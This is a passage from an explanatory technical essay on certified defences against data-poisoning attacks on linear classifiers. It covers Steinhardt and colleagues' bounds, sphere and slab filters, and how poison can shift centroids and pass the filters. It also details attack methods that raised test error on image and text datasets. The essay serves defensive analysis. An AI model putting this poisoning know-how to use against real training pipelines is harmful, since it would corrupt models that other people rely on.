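A conference reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper doubted that the candidate attack gave a valid lower bound. The reviewer argued that the algorithm only approaches the solution of the game, and asked why its early points should form a good attack and why not repeat the final point εn times instead. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that the lower bound holds, because any feasible attack gives a value no higher than M.

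The one-dimensional example shows the problem with repeating the final point. With a radius of 100, M is 1.03 and the best θ is 0. When θ is slightly positive, the worst positive point is at x = −98, and when θ is slightly negative, it is at x = 102, far out on the correct side. As the algorithm runs, θ moves back and forth around zero, so the algorithm collects both kinds of point. About 84% are at −98 and 16% at 102, a ratio that balances their pulls on θ against that of the clean data. Training on this mixture gives a loss of 1.03, exactly M.

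If the analyst instead repeated the last point and it was at 102, the model would fit everything with zero loss and the attack would fail. Repeating the point at −98 would give a loss of 1.02. Each point on the list is the worst point for one particular θ, but the defender will choose a different θ after seeing the poison. The list works as an attack because it covers the models the defender might choose.

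This makes the candidate attack nearly optimal for raising M, but raising M does not necessarily damage the classifier. With a radius of 3, the attack consists of 60 copies of the point at −1, and it achieves the maximum possible training loss of 0.045 without making any clean prediction wrong. Koh and colleagues later modified the algorithm for this reason when they based one of their attacks on it.

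### Can the attacker exploit overfitting?

The derivation began by treating the loss on the clean training points as if it were the test loss. An attacker might try to exploit this by steering the defender towards a model that fits the clean points well but does badly on fresh data. C(θ̂) would then stay low, and the bound would not reflect the high test loss.

For a single model chosen in advance, the law of large numbers brings the two losses together. That is not enough here, since the attacker sees the clean sample before influencing the model. The argument needs uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every permitted θ at once. Steinhardt and colleagues take it from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. Suppose no input is longer than R and no weight vector is longer than ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data,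 the test loss of every permitted θ exceeds its clean training loss by at most

E = ρR × (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))).

The product ρR is the largest score any input could receive. The number of features does not appear in the bound, which is encouraging for a dataset like IMDB, which has more features than points. The guarantee covers all θ, so it holds however the attacker chose the poison.

With δ = 0.05 and ρR = 10, the formula gives an E of 0.20 for IMDB, 0.28 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.76 for Dogfish, which has only 1,800 clean points. Even in the one-dimensional example, where ρR is 2, E is 0.14, about three times the bound of 0.045. Steinhardt and colleagues do not add E to their published bounds, and the reviewer who questioned the lower bound also complained that the paper did not report ρ. The theorem shows that a defender could rule out overfitting attacks with enough data and a tight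 enough cap, but a U* of 0.05 does not prove that the test loss is below 0.05.

Lowering ρ shrinks E but leaves the defender fewer models to choose from, which can raise U*. In the example with radius 1, the bound was 0 at θ = 1, but with ρ = 0.5 the lowest available value is 0.015.

These formulas cover the worst possible distribution, and the real gap is usually much smaller. There is also some direct evidence that known attacks do not work through overfitting. Koh and colleagues varied the defender's regularization on the Enron data by a factor of a hundred while keeping the attacks fixed. For attacks against the sphere filter, test error generally rose with stronger regularization, but it should have fallen if the attacks had relied on overfitting. An analyst can also train on the candidate attack and measure the loss on held-out clean data, though this checks only one attack.

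### What happens to the clean points that the filter deletes

The assumption that the defender keeps all the clean points is harder to justify theoretically. Steinhardt and colleagues report that training with and without the deleted points seemed to give similar results, but they acknowledge that the difference could in theory create a vulnerability. Another reviewer asked them to explain further why this was not a real concern.

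The certified bound can be too low if it is computed on the full clean data but the defender trains only on the points the filter keeps. Suppose there are two features, and 90% of the clean points in the positive class are at (2, 0) and 10% are at (0, 4). The negative class is the mirror image. The positive centroid is (1.8, 0.4), so a sphere filter with radius 1 keeps the large group and deletes the small one, which is about 4 away. On the full clean data, a model such as θ = (1.25, 0.625) has zero loss on every clean point and every feasible poisoned point, so the certified bound is 0. But the second feature is zero for every clean point the filter keeps, so a regularized SVM trained on those points gives it no weight. Every point in the deleted group then has a score of 0 and a loss of 1, which makes the average clean loss 0.1 even without an attack.

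This is an extreme case, with a tight threshold and a minority that looks nothing like the rest of its class. But real data do contain such minorities, and a distance filter removes them first. The defender can easily check for part of the problem at the design stage by filtering the clean data, training on what is left, and comparing the model's loss on all the clean points with that of a model trained without the filter. If the two losses differ noticeably, the bound does not describe the actual defender, who trains without the removed points. The check does not cover an attacker who makes the missing points matter more by pushing θ in a direction that only their loss terms would have counteracted.

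With a fixed filter, the assumption would hold if the algorithm ran only on the clean points that survive filtering. The bound would then cover only the loss on those points, not on test data that resemble the clean points the filter removed.

### Why the loss has to be convex

A loss is convex in θ if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every local minimum of such a function is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient methods can find the lowest training loss. The hinge and logistic losses are convex for a linear model.

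The argument needs convexity for two reasons. The more important is that M describes a defender who finds the θ with the lowest training loss, and convexity lets training find it. M ≤ U(θ) holds even for non-convex losses, because the attacker can only gain by moving second. But with a neural network, the attacker might add points that cause training to get stuck in a bad local minimum, and the trained model could then have a loss above both M and U*. Steinhardt and colleagues accept that their upper bounds are not valid for non-convex losses, although the algorithm may still produce useful attacks. Convexity also makes the bound tight, because the regret guarantee depends on it. Without convexity, a large gap could remain between U* and the candidate attack.

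*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes the 2017 bounds as applying to linear models trained with gradient descent, but they apply to any training method that reaches the minimum loss. A defender who stops training early can add the excess loss to the bound. For example, if the final loss is at most 0.01 above the minimum, C(θ̂) is at most M + 0.01.

The analyst computes the bound for models whose weight vector has length at most ρ. The bound holds only if the defender trains with the same cap, or with a penalty included in the calculation, as in the 2018 version.

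### From a loss bound to an error bound

Most people want to know the error rate rather than the hinge loss. The average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate, so the bound of 0.045 in the one-dimensional example with radius 3 means that the error rate on the clean points is at most 4.5%. The true worst-case error rate in that example is zero.

The conversion does not work in reverse. An average loss of 0.5 could mean that half of the points are slightly wrong, that 5% of them are very wrong, or that all of them are correct with scores of only 0.5. The certified bound is informative about errors mainly when it is small. A bound of 1 or more does not limit the error rate, and a bound above 0.5 does not rule out a classifier that does no better than a coin toss on two equally common classes.

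### A tool for the design stage

Computing C(θ) requires the clean points without the poison. A defender who could separate the two in a live system would not need a filter, so Steinhardt and colleagues present the bound as a way to assess a defence while designing it, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. For example, someone building an image classifier could compute the bound for a proposed filter on several known image datasets. Low bounds on all of them would give more confidence in a system later trained on strangers' uploads, provided those uploads resemble the known datasets.

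This limits what "certified" can mean. One reviewer warned that readers might misinterpret "certificate" because the term has a strong meaning in complexity theory. In a 2021 course lecture on Steinhardt and colleagues, Lisa Oakley said more bluntly that certification does not apply to deployed systems, and that when the theoretical assumptions fail, it covers only an empirically good attack and not every attack. Her second claim seems slightly too harsh. Even if the training loss is a poor stand-in for the test loss, M ≤ U* still holds for every feasible attack. The defender therefore still has a guarantee about training loss, which is less than they wanted but more than a test against one attack would provide.

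The derivation also lets the defender of a live system bound the loss on the surviving clean points after training. The defender can see the total loss on all the points that passed the filter. Since no loss is negative, the total on the clean ones cannot be higher, even though the defender doesn't know which ones they are. If 10,300 points survive with an average loss of 0.05, the total is 515. If the defender is confident that at least 10,000 of them are clean, their average loss is at most 0.0515. This bound needs no clean copy of the data and no oracle centroids, but it leaves out the deleted points and is available only after the poison has arrived. U* can be computed in advance, while the defender can still choose a different radius or collect more data.

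## Certified bounds on images and text with true centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their algorithm on all four datasets, using a linear SVM with both the oracle sphere and slab filters. For a range of poison fractions, they computed the certified bound U*, then trained an SVM on the clean data plus the candidate attack and measured the resulting loss. This loss is close to the bound on the image datasets but far below it on the text datasets.

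### What separates the bound from the damage

Let θ̂ be the model trained on the clean data and the candidate attack, and let A = C(θ̂) + P(θ̂) be its training loss. Then

U* − test loss = (U* − A) + P(θ̂) + (C(θ̂) − test loss).

Proposition 1 bounds the difference U* − A. If this difference is small, a longer run or a better search cannot change the estimate of the minimax loss M by much.

P(θ̂) is the loss on the poison, which raises the bound without hurting any user. It made up all of the 0.045 in the one-dimensional example with radius 3. C(θ̂) − test loss is the difference between the loss on the clean training points and the loss on fresh data. It is often slightly negative because models tend to do better on the data they trained on.

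The error rate can be even lower, so an analyst needs to compare test error before and after the attack to judge the harm.

### MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish

Earlier attacks succeeded on both image datasets when no filter was in place. With the two oracle filters, the certified bound stays below 0.1 on both datasets, even at ε = 0.3. At that level the attacker adds about 3,900 images to MNIST-1-7 and 540 to Dogfish, which makes nearly a quarter of each training set poison. The candidate attack's training loss almost equals the bound.

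The hinge loss is never lower than the error rate, so Steinhardt and colleagues could also certify test errors of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

A bound this low at ε = 0.3 also reveals something about the feasible set. For the model θ at which the algorithm found its lowest value,

U* = C(θ) + 0.3 × (highest loss of any feasible point).

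If the total is below 0.1, the highest feasible loss is below 1/3, so y⟨θ, x⟩ is above 2/3 for every feasible point. A single linear model therefore correctly classifies every point the attacker could get past the filters.

The same θ gives a valid bound at any other poison fraction, because only the multiplier changes. This holds only because the filter is fixed. With as many poisoned points as clean ones (ε = 1), the bound is still below 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

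Each certified error applies only to the filter it was computed for. A reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues complained that it did not report the thresholds used in the experiments. If they match the 70th percentile in the paper's illustrations, each filter deletes 30% of the clean data, and a defender who wants to delete only 5% would have to compute a new, higher bound. The certified error for Dogfish also depends more on the assumption that training loss resembles test loss, because that dataset has fewer points than dimensions.

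The 4% is weaker evidence than the certified errors because it covers only the attacks the researchers tried. Koh and colleagues later did more damage on Dogfish with a tenth of the poison, although the filters they faced deleted only 5% of each class and estimated the centroids from poisoned data.

### Why the simpler attacks fell short

Steinhardt and colleagues compared the candidate attack with two simpler ones, gradient ascent and label flipping. With these filters in place, both simpler attacks were clearly less effective at raising training loss, test loss and test error.

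The gradient attack follows the approach Biggio and colleagues used in 2012, but whenever a step moves a poisoned point out of the feasible set, the attack returns it to the nearest feasible point. This is a local search, so it can stop where no small step improves the attack, even when a much better location exists.

The hinge loss makes this worse. As Koh and colleagues explain, the loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attack needs that second derivative to predict how the trained model will change when a poisoned point moves. Without it, the formula holds the influence of the clean points constant, although more of them counteract the poisoning as the model gets worse. The 2017 algorithm avoids the problem by solving directly for the worst feasible point under each model.

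Label flipping copies genuine points and gives them the opposite label. When the classes are well separated, the slab filter deletes most of these copies. Koh and colleagues later tried a version that flips the labels of test examples, which was also much weaker than attacks that choose the features. They concluded that an attacker facing such filters seems to need control over the features to do much damage with a few points.

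### Whole-number inputs

Word counts in the text datasets must be whole numbers, so finding the worst feasible point becomes an integer quadratic program. The earlier quadratic program is convex, so a solver can move steadily towards the best answer. Restricting the unknowns to whole numbers makes the feasible set non-convex, and in the worst case a solver has to search through an enormous number of combinations. On IMDB at ε = 0.03, the algorithm needs a worst point for each label in each of 750 rounds, which makes 1,500 integer programs with 89,527 unknowns each.

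Steinhardt and colleagues handled the bound and the attack separately. For the bound, they allowed fractional word counts. U* remains valid because the larger feasible set still contains every real document.

However, the relaxed bound also covers documents with fractional word counts, which nobody could write. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 words a weight of −0.01, the positive centroid is close to zero, and the sphere has a radius of 10, and ignore the slab for now. A document with 0.1 of every word lies exactly 10 from zero, because 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Its score is −10, so with the label +1 its loss is 11. A real document at the same distance can contain at most 100 of these words, once each, which gives a score of −1 and a loss of 2. At ε = 0.03, the worst point adds 0.33 to the relaxed bound, but would add only 0.06 if the solver could enforce whole-number counts.

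An attack needs real documents, which have whole-number word counts. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues used an integer-programming solver to search for damaging whole-number points, without a guarantee of finding the worst ones. IMDB was too large for this, so they solved the relaxed problem, which allows fractional counts, and rounded the answer at random. A count of 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, which preserves the average.

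However, rounding can move a point outside the sphere. The fractional document above would round to one with about 1,000 words, about 32 from zero, and the filter would delete it. Koh and colleagues report that the 2017 attack used a cautious threshold so that points would still pass after rounding. In the example, the attacker would have to search within a radius of about 1 to end up near 10. That search would miss a document containing 100 especially damaging words once each, which needs no rounding and would pass the real filter. The cautious threshold therefore made the attack weaker than it had to be.

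### Enron and IMDB

Both text datasets were much easier to attack than the image datasets. On IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues added 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the clean data. This raised the test error from 12% to 23%, or about 2,750 more errors on the 25,000 test reviews. The filter used the true centroids, so poisoned centroids cannot explain the failure.

On IMDB, label flipping failed and gradient ascent was too slow to run. Someone who had tested only these two simpler attacks could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the filter worked.

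The gap between the bound and the attack is wide on both text datasets. Since the bound allows fractional documents and the attack does not, the true M could be close to either. An analyst can measure how much of the gap comes from requiring whole numbers by training another model on the fractional points, before any rounding. Proposition 1 applies to those points, so their training loss should come close to U*. If it does, the algorithm has converged, and the remaining gap comes from the difference between fractional and real documents. More rounds will not narrow that gap, but a better integer solver or rounding method might. If a solver could find the worst whole-number point exactly in every round, the proposition would apply to real documents too.

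In small problems, researchers can sometimes compute the best attack exactly and see whether a gap comes from a weak attack or a loose bound. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) does this for learned indexes, database structures that use a regression line to predict where a record is stored. The attacker inserts extra keys to make the predictions worse. In 3,000 cases with a known optimum, an existing greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the highest possible loss, and the paper's upper bound was never more than 9.2% above that highest loss. In a separate set of 3,000 cases, the bound was 3% above the greedy attack's loss on average and 25% above it at worst. The regression has a single input feature, so these results are not evidence that the gaps would be as small for text models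 with thousands of word features.

### Acting on the result

A low bound justifies using the filter against indiscriminate attacks, for the model, thresholds and poison fraction in the calculation and for data that resemble the clean sample. This holds even if every known attack is weak. For a system like Dogfish, the small gap in training loss means that more computing will barely lower U*. A defender who cannot accept a certified error of 10% therefore has to change the filter, the model or the data, or find a different kind of bound that leaves out the loss on the poison.

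A high bound together with an attack that does real damage shows that the defended classifier is vulnerable. The evidence from the attack doesn't depend on the bound's assumptions, because the poisoned points pass the filter and the test error rises when the defender trains on them. But the result applies to only one classifier. The reviewer who asked about the thresholds pointed out that Steinhardt and colleagues built their attack for a particular model, loss and regularization, and that a different model might resist it better. A better attack could also cause more error than they measured. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% test error on IMDB with the same amount of poison, though against a less strict defender.

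When the bound is high and the known attacks are weak, the defender doesn't yet know whether the filter works. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* calls certificates based on relaxations "incomplete", meaning they can fail to certify a safe model.

The analyst can use the three terms of the gap to decide what to try next. If U* is far above A, the analyst should run the algorithm for longer or look for better whole-number points. If U* and A are close but P(θ̂) is large, the model is not fitting the poison, and the analyst should try an attack that is easier to fit.

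One could also try to bound the clean loss directly, excluding the loss on the poison. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* does this for an attacker who chooses the features of a fixed number of points and faces no filter. On eight datasets, a general-purpose solver using its formulation found much tighter upper bounds within a fixed time limit, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult. Until there is a tighter bound or a successful attack, a cautious defender should treat the dataset as exposed. The defender can use the formula for U(θ) to find the largest poison fraction at which the bound is still acceptable.

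## When the poison moves the centroids

The certified errors of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish depend on centroids that the attacker cannot move. Most defenders have to compute the centroids from the training data, poison included, so their filter is data-dependent. The attacker can then use the same poisoned points to mislead the classifier and move the filter.

### How far a centroid can move

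Suppose the two classes have equal numbers of clean points and the attacker gives all the poison the same label. Poison then makes up ε/(0.5 + ε) of that class, which is 5.7% at ε = 0.03 and 37.5% at ε = 0.3. The class centroid moves that same fraction of the distance from the clean centroid to the mean of the poison. At ε = 0.3, poison whose mean is 8 units from the clean centroid moves the centroid by 3 units.

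The sphere filter limits how far away the poison can be, but the sphere moves with the centroid. At ε = 0.3, poison at distance 1.6r from the clean centroid is only r from the new one, so it passes. In general, the poison can be up to (1 + 2ε)r from the clean centroid, and it can move the centroid by up to 2εr. That is 0.06r at ε = 0.03 and 0.6r at ε = 0.3. (These figures assume that the thresholds stay fixed, as they do in the 2017 paper.)

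### How the slab turns

The slab filter depends on the line between the centroids. If one centroid moves sideways, the line and the slab both turn. If the centroids move closer together, the slab gets wider, because its half-width is the threshold divided by the distance between the centroids.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the centroids were at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the radius was 3 and the slab threshold was 6. With those true centroids, every positive point that passes both filters has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.5. Now suppose ε = 0.3 and all the poison is at (−2.56, 1.5) with the label +1. This point is beyond the negative centroid, and both oracle filters would remove it. But the poison moves the positive centroid to (0.29, 0.56), which turns the line between the centroids by 14 degrees and increases the slab's half-width from 1.5 to about 2.5. The poison is now 3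 from its centroid and has a slab score of 6, so it just passes both filters. At ε = 0.03, poison placed at a single point can pass only if its horizontal coordinate is at least 0.27, which is still on the positive side.

A small poison fraction can have a much larger effect when the classes are wide compared with the distance between them. For example, with 10,000 features of variance 1, centroids 4 apart and a radius of 100, poison at ε = 0.03 can move a centroid by up to 6, which is more than the distance between the classes. If the attacker places the poison 60 from the positive centroid, with components of 51 towards the negative class and 32 at right angles to that direction, the centroid moves by 3.4. The line between the centroids then turns by 58 degrees, making it perpendicular to the poison's offset from the new centroid. The poison's slab score is therefore zero, so even a very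 strict slab threshold would not remove it. The poison is also only 57 from the new centroid, while a typical clean point is about 100 away.

### Searching over whole attacks

To find the worst attack on a data-dependent filter, Steinhardt and colleagues keep the outer loop of their algorithm but change the inner search. With a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given θ is a single point repeated εn times. When the filter depends on the data, each poisoned point affects where the others can be placed without being removed, so the search has to optimize over all the poisoned points together.

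They describe an attack as a distribution π, a set of locations with weights that add up to 1. The weights can take any value, not just whole multiples of 1/(εn), which only gives the attacker more options. The upper bound for a given model becomes

Ũ(θ) = C(θ) + ε × max over π of {average loss of θ under π},

where every location in π must pass the filter that π itself produces.

The search needs at most four locations, one with positive hinge loss and one with zero loss in each class. Two positive-loss locations in the same class can be merged at their weighted average without moving the centroid, so the filter does not change. The merged location still passes because the region inside the filter is convex, and the average loss stays the same because hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive. Zero-loss locations merge in the same way. They help the attacker by moving the centroid so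 that the positive-loss points can be placed farther out and still pass the filter.

Let p_y be the share of the clean data in class y, x_a and x_b the two poison locations in that class, and π_a and π_b their weights. The poisoned centroid is

μ̂_y = (p_y μ_y + ε(π_a x_a + π_b x_b)) / (p_y + ε(π_a + π_b)).

(The formula printed in the paper's appendix leaves out ε, so anyone implementing it needs to put it back.)

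For fixed weights, the losses, distances and slab scores depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four poison locations, the two clean centroids and θ. A squared distance, for example, is ⟨x, x⟩ − 2⟨x, μ⟩ + ⟨μ, μ⟩. The algorithm therefore searches for a 7×7 table of inner products rather than the locations themselves. The table has 28 distinct entries, and the analyst already knows the six that involve only the centroids and θ.

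The objective and all the filter constraints are linear in the entries of this table of inner products. The table must also be positive semidefinite, which ensures that some set of real vectors has those inner products. The problem is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The program is equally small for MNIST-1-7, with 784 features, and Dogfish, with 2,048. The analyst can convert its solution back into points.

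The remaining difficulty is that the weights multiply the unknown inner products, which makes the problem nonlinear if both are variables. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore draw the four weights at random many times, solve the problem for each draw, and keep the highest loss.

### Why the duality argument fails

For a fixed filter, Proposition 1 guarantees that the candidate attack comes close to the certified bound. The proof pools the worst points from all rounds into one attack, which works because a fixed filter accepts those points whatever else is in the data.

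With a data-dependent filter, two sets of poison that each pass alone can fail when combined. Suppose the defense uses only the sphere filter, with a radius of 3 and ε = 0.3. Poison placed 4.8 from the clean centroid passes if it is all on the left or all on the right. If the attacker puts half on each side, the centroid stays in the middle and the filter removes all the poison. The set of allowed distributions is therefore not convex.

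Steinhardt and colleagues therefore build a separate attack from each round by drawing εn points from that round's distribution, and they keep the attack that works best. That attack is not guaranteed to come close to the upper bound.

### How far the result is still a bound

The minimax loss M is still at most Ũ(θ), because moving second cannot hurt the attacker. But computing Ũ(θ) requires the true maximum over π, and random sampling may miss it. The computed value can then be too low, which makes the filter look safer than it is. With a fixed filter, poor optimization over θ could only make the bound too high.

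The algorithm also makes this error worse by storing the lowest value of Ũ(θ) from all rounds, which favours rounds where the sampling missed the strongest attacks. An analyst can at least recheck the chosen θ with many more draws.

Random sampling can easily miss some important attacks. The strongest MNIST-1-7 attack that Steinhardt and colleagues show puts almost all its weight on one location. With uniform draws, a given location gets more than 95% of the weight only about once in 8,000 draws. It would make sense to also test such lopsided weights deliberately.

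Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that this method lacks rigorous guarantees, although they write in their introduction that it can "certify" the two image datasets at low poison fractions. I would call the result an estimate of an upper bound.

A cruder method does give a valid upper bound on M. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have the same radius r and slab threshold s, and let D be the distance between the clean centroids. If all the poison passes the data-dependent filter, it must also pass a fixed filter around the clean centroids with radius (1 + 2ε)r and slab threshold s + 2εr(r + D). The analyst can then run the ordinary algorithm using the fixed filter's larger feasible set.

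In the two-dimensional example at ε = 0.3, the enlarged slab lets positive points reach −2.65 on the horizontal axis, barely further than the −2.56 that the attack reached. In the example with 10,000 features, however, the enlarged slab is wider than the sphere, so it excludes nothing.

Both methods assume that all the poison passes the filter. With a fixed filter, this assumption doesn't weaken the attack, because deleted points have no effect. With a data-dependent filter, a poisoned point can help move the centroid before the filter deletes it. In a class of 1,000 clean points, one poisoned point about 1,800 from the centroid moves it by 1.8, as much as the 600 poisoned points do in the two-dimensional example. Limits on valid inputs can rule out such a point, or the defender can delete extreme points before computing the centroids.

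The assumption that the defender keeps every clean point also becomes less realistic. In the two-dimensional example, a clean positive point at (3.5, 0) passes the oracle filters but is 3.26 from the poisoned centroid, so the sphere filter deletes it. When the attacker moves the centroid towards the other class, the filter deletes clean points on the side away from that class, which are some of the easiest to classify.

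### Results on the two image datasets

At ε = 0.3, the attacks on the data-dependent filter did far more damage than any attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried against the oracle filter, where the error never rose above 4%.

| Dataset | Test error, clean → poisoned | Test hinge loss, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% → 40% | 0.03 → 0.69 |
| Dogfish | 1% → 22% | 0.05 → 0.59 |

In the MNIST-1-7 attack, the main group of poisoned points lies far beyond the centroid of the other class. As in the two-dimensional example, these points shift their own class's centroid, which turns the slab enough for them to pass the slab filter. The sphere filter alone is too loose to remove them.

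These error rates come from training on actual poisoned data, so they do not depend on whether the random sampling found the true maximum. However, the semidefinite program does not limit individual pixels, so the poisoned points for MNIST-1-7 may not be valid images. An attacker who has to upload real images might do less damage. The attack on Dogfish sets the image network's features directly, but a real attacker would have to find an image that produces them, which might also reduce the damage.

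With less poison, the highest training loss is much lower. On MNIST-1-7, it was 0.12 for ε up to 0.05, or about 650 added images. If that is a true upper bound, at most 12% of the clean training points can be misclassified. Steinhardt and colleagues report similar results for Dogfish.

Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that data-dependent filters seem more vulnerable as well as harder to analyse. These filters are clearly more vulnerable at ε = 0.3, but few attackers could supply nearly a quarter of a training set. The results at 5% are more relevant to most defenders and suggest that poisoned centroids are manageable when the classes are well separated. The researchers did not run this test on the text datasets, where the classes overlap more and the centroids should be easier to exploit.

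### Moving a centroid over time

Many systems retrain regularly, which gives an attacker the chance to move a centroid gradually. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied a detector that accepts any new input within a fixed radius of the centroid and then updates the centroid with it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies outside this sphere. The best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the current sphere, in the direction of that input.

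The speed of the attack depends on how much old data the detector keeps and how much of the new data is clean. Here n is the number of initial points, or the window size if the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, and i is the number of attack points.

| Setting | Shift of the centroid, in radii | Attack needed for a shift of 3 radii |
|---|---|---|
| All past data count, all new data are malicious | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 19n points |
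| Fixed window, all new data are malicious | i/n | 3n points |
| Fixed window, attacker supplies a share ν of new data | At most ν/(1 − ν) on average | At least 75% of new data |

The first result is reassuring, but a detector that never discards old data cannot adapt when normal behaviour changes. With a fixed window, the attacker's progress no longer slows down. The figures for the window assume that each new point replaces an average one. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that replaces the new point's nearest neighbour, which they hoped would preserve the variety of the data, but the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and faster in higher dimensions.

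When clean data keep arriving, the shift has a limit. Each attack point pushes the centroid outward by r/n, while each clean point pulls it back by an average of 1/n of the distance it has moved. The two effects balance at a shift of ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack continues, which is also the limit for a single training set. For example, poison that makes up 37.5% of a class can move the class centroid by 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 radii.

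That calculation assumes the detector accepts every clean point. As the sphere moves, it starts to reject some of them, and those points no longer help pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest tracking how often the detector rejects clean data and, if the rate passes a limit, stopping the updates and restoring an earlier centroid. With 5% malicious data and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the maximum average shift is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector rejects no clean data.

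They tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 known exploits as the malicious inputs. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit furthest from the centroid, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, consistent with the calculated 15.2%.

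A centroid shift that is small relative to the radius can still be large for a slab filter. In the example with 10,000 features, a shift of 0.06 radii is 6 units, but the two class centroids are only 4 units apart. A defender should therefore compare the possible shift with the distance between the centroids as well as with the radius.

### Centroids from a trusted sample

Defenders still judge training points by their distance from class means. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), for example, describes defences that look for tight clusters close to the opposite class's mean and far from the mean of their labelled class. If such a cluster makes up 37.5% of its labelled class, it pulls that class's mean toward itself and reduces the distance between them by 37.5%.

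The most direct remedy is to compute the centroids from data that the attacker cannot change. *SAGE* (2026) takes a related approach to targeted and backdoor attacks, using a small set of independently verified examples to clean the training data. Computing the centroids from a trusted sample keeps the sphere and slab filters fixed regardless of the poison, so the analyst can compute the ordinary certified bound. That calculation should use the centroids estimated from the sample, because the filter will use them too.

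Wang and colleagues worked out when such a filter stops an attacker from reaching a chosen target model. Every update to their logistic regression model adds a positive multiple of yx to θ, so the attacker can move θ only in directions that the feasible points allow.

When the feasible set surrounds the origin, the attacker can reach any target, and the number of poisoned points needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Each halving of the remaining distance to the target therefore takes about the same number of points.

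A smaller feasible set can make some targets unreachable, however much poison the attacker adds. In the two-dimensional example, a sphere of radius 1.9 excludes the origin, and the points inside it can move θ only within about 72 degrees of the direction from the negative centroid to the positive one. A slab with a half-width of 1.9 allows any direction within 90 degrees, so it rules out slightly fewer targets. But a slab can be much narrower than a sphere that keeps the same share of clean points. This is especially true in high dimensions, where a sphere large enough to hold the clean data often contains the origin.

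Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets by trying to reverse the clean model with 80 to 200 poisoned points. The slab filter gave the strongest protection. By their theory, the attacker could not reach the target even when the slab thresholds were loose enough to keep 70–80% of the clean points. But an attacker who cannot reach one target may still reach a different model that does a lot of damage.

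The trusted sample also has to be large enough. With 10,000 features of variance 1, a centroid estimated from 1,000 points is typically off by about 3.2. If the true centroids are 4 apart, the errors in the two estimates rotate the line between them by about 48 degrees, even without poison. In the earlier example, where only 100 features had variance 1 and the rest had 0.01, the same sample size gives a rotation of only about 9 degrees. A defender can check whether the sample is large enough by splitting it in half and comparing the lines from the two halves.

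### Robust centroids

Without a trusted sample, the defender can replace the mean with an estimate that is harder to move, such as the median of each feature. One extremely distant point has almost no effect on the median, but small errors in each feature add up in high dimensions. In the example with 10,000 features, if the features are Gaussian, poison making up 5.7% of a class can move the median by about 7.5, whereas poison within the sphere could move the mean by 6.

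For Gaussian data, the more advanced estimators mentioned earlier have an error of at most roughly a constant times the share of poison. If the constant were 5, poison making up 5.7% of one class would move its centroid by about 0.3 and turn the line by at most about 4 degrees. Even this small turn matters when the radius is 100, because poison could then reach about 9 in the wrong direction along the true line instead of 2.

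The constant is also hard to determine for real data. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the theory behind these estimators focuses on how errors scale rather than on good numerical guarantees for a particular dataset. If a defender has a reliable limit δ on how far each centroid can move, the fixed-filter calculation works again with radius r + δ and slab threshold s + δ(2r + D).

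## How attacks are fitted inside the feasible set

A certified bound can be high because the filter is weak or just because the bound is loose, and a defender has to attack the filter as hard as possible to find out which. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks in 2018 that suit this purpose. All three look for harmful points that the filter will keep, but each uses a different method to avoid the heavy computation of predicting what the defender will learn from them.

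### The two-level problem

The attacker chooses εn points from the feasible set F so that the trained model has the highest possible test loss:

maximize over poison in F: test loss of θ̂,

where θ̂ minimizes (λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average loss on the clean and poisoned points.

The outer level chooses the points, and the inner level trains the model on them. Koh and colleagues use the hinge loss in place of the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps. They also assume that the defender keeps every clean point, which they note favours the defender, since an attacker might cause the filter to delete especially useful clean points.

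If the filter is data-dependent, the feasible set F also changes with the poison. The attacker then alternates between choosing points for the current filter and recomputing the filter from the new data. At poison fractions of 3% or less, the centroids barely move, so the attacker can fit the filter once to the clean data with little reduction in the attack's effectiveness.

A small example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose a model is trained with no regularization penalty on 1,000 clean points, half at x = 2 with label +1 and half at x = −2 with label −1. The attacker adds 30 points with label +1, all at the same x. At x = −66, they pull θ down with a total force of 1,980, while the clean points pull it up with 2,000, so θ stays at 0.5 and every clean point has zero loss. At x = −67, the poison pulls with 2,010, θ drops to −0.015, and the model misclassifies every clean point. An attacker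 who starts at −40 and tries small moves sees no change in the test loss.

The change is usually less abrupt in real data, but the test loss can still have flat stretches and local maxima where a search gets stuck. Checking each new set of points also requires retraining the model.

### Why two distinct points are enough

On IMDB at ε = 3%, an attacker who places each poisoned review separately must choose about 67 million numbers. Koh and colleagues prove that if the feasible set for each class is convex, two distinct points, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression. The attacker then only needs to choose those two points and how often to repeat each one.

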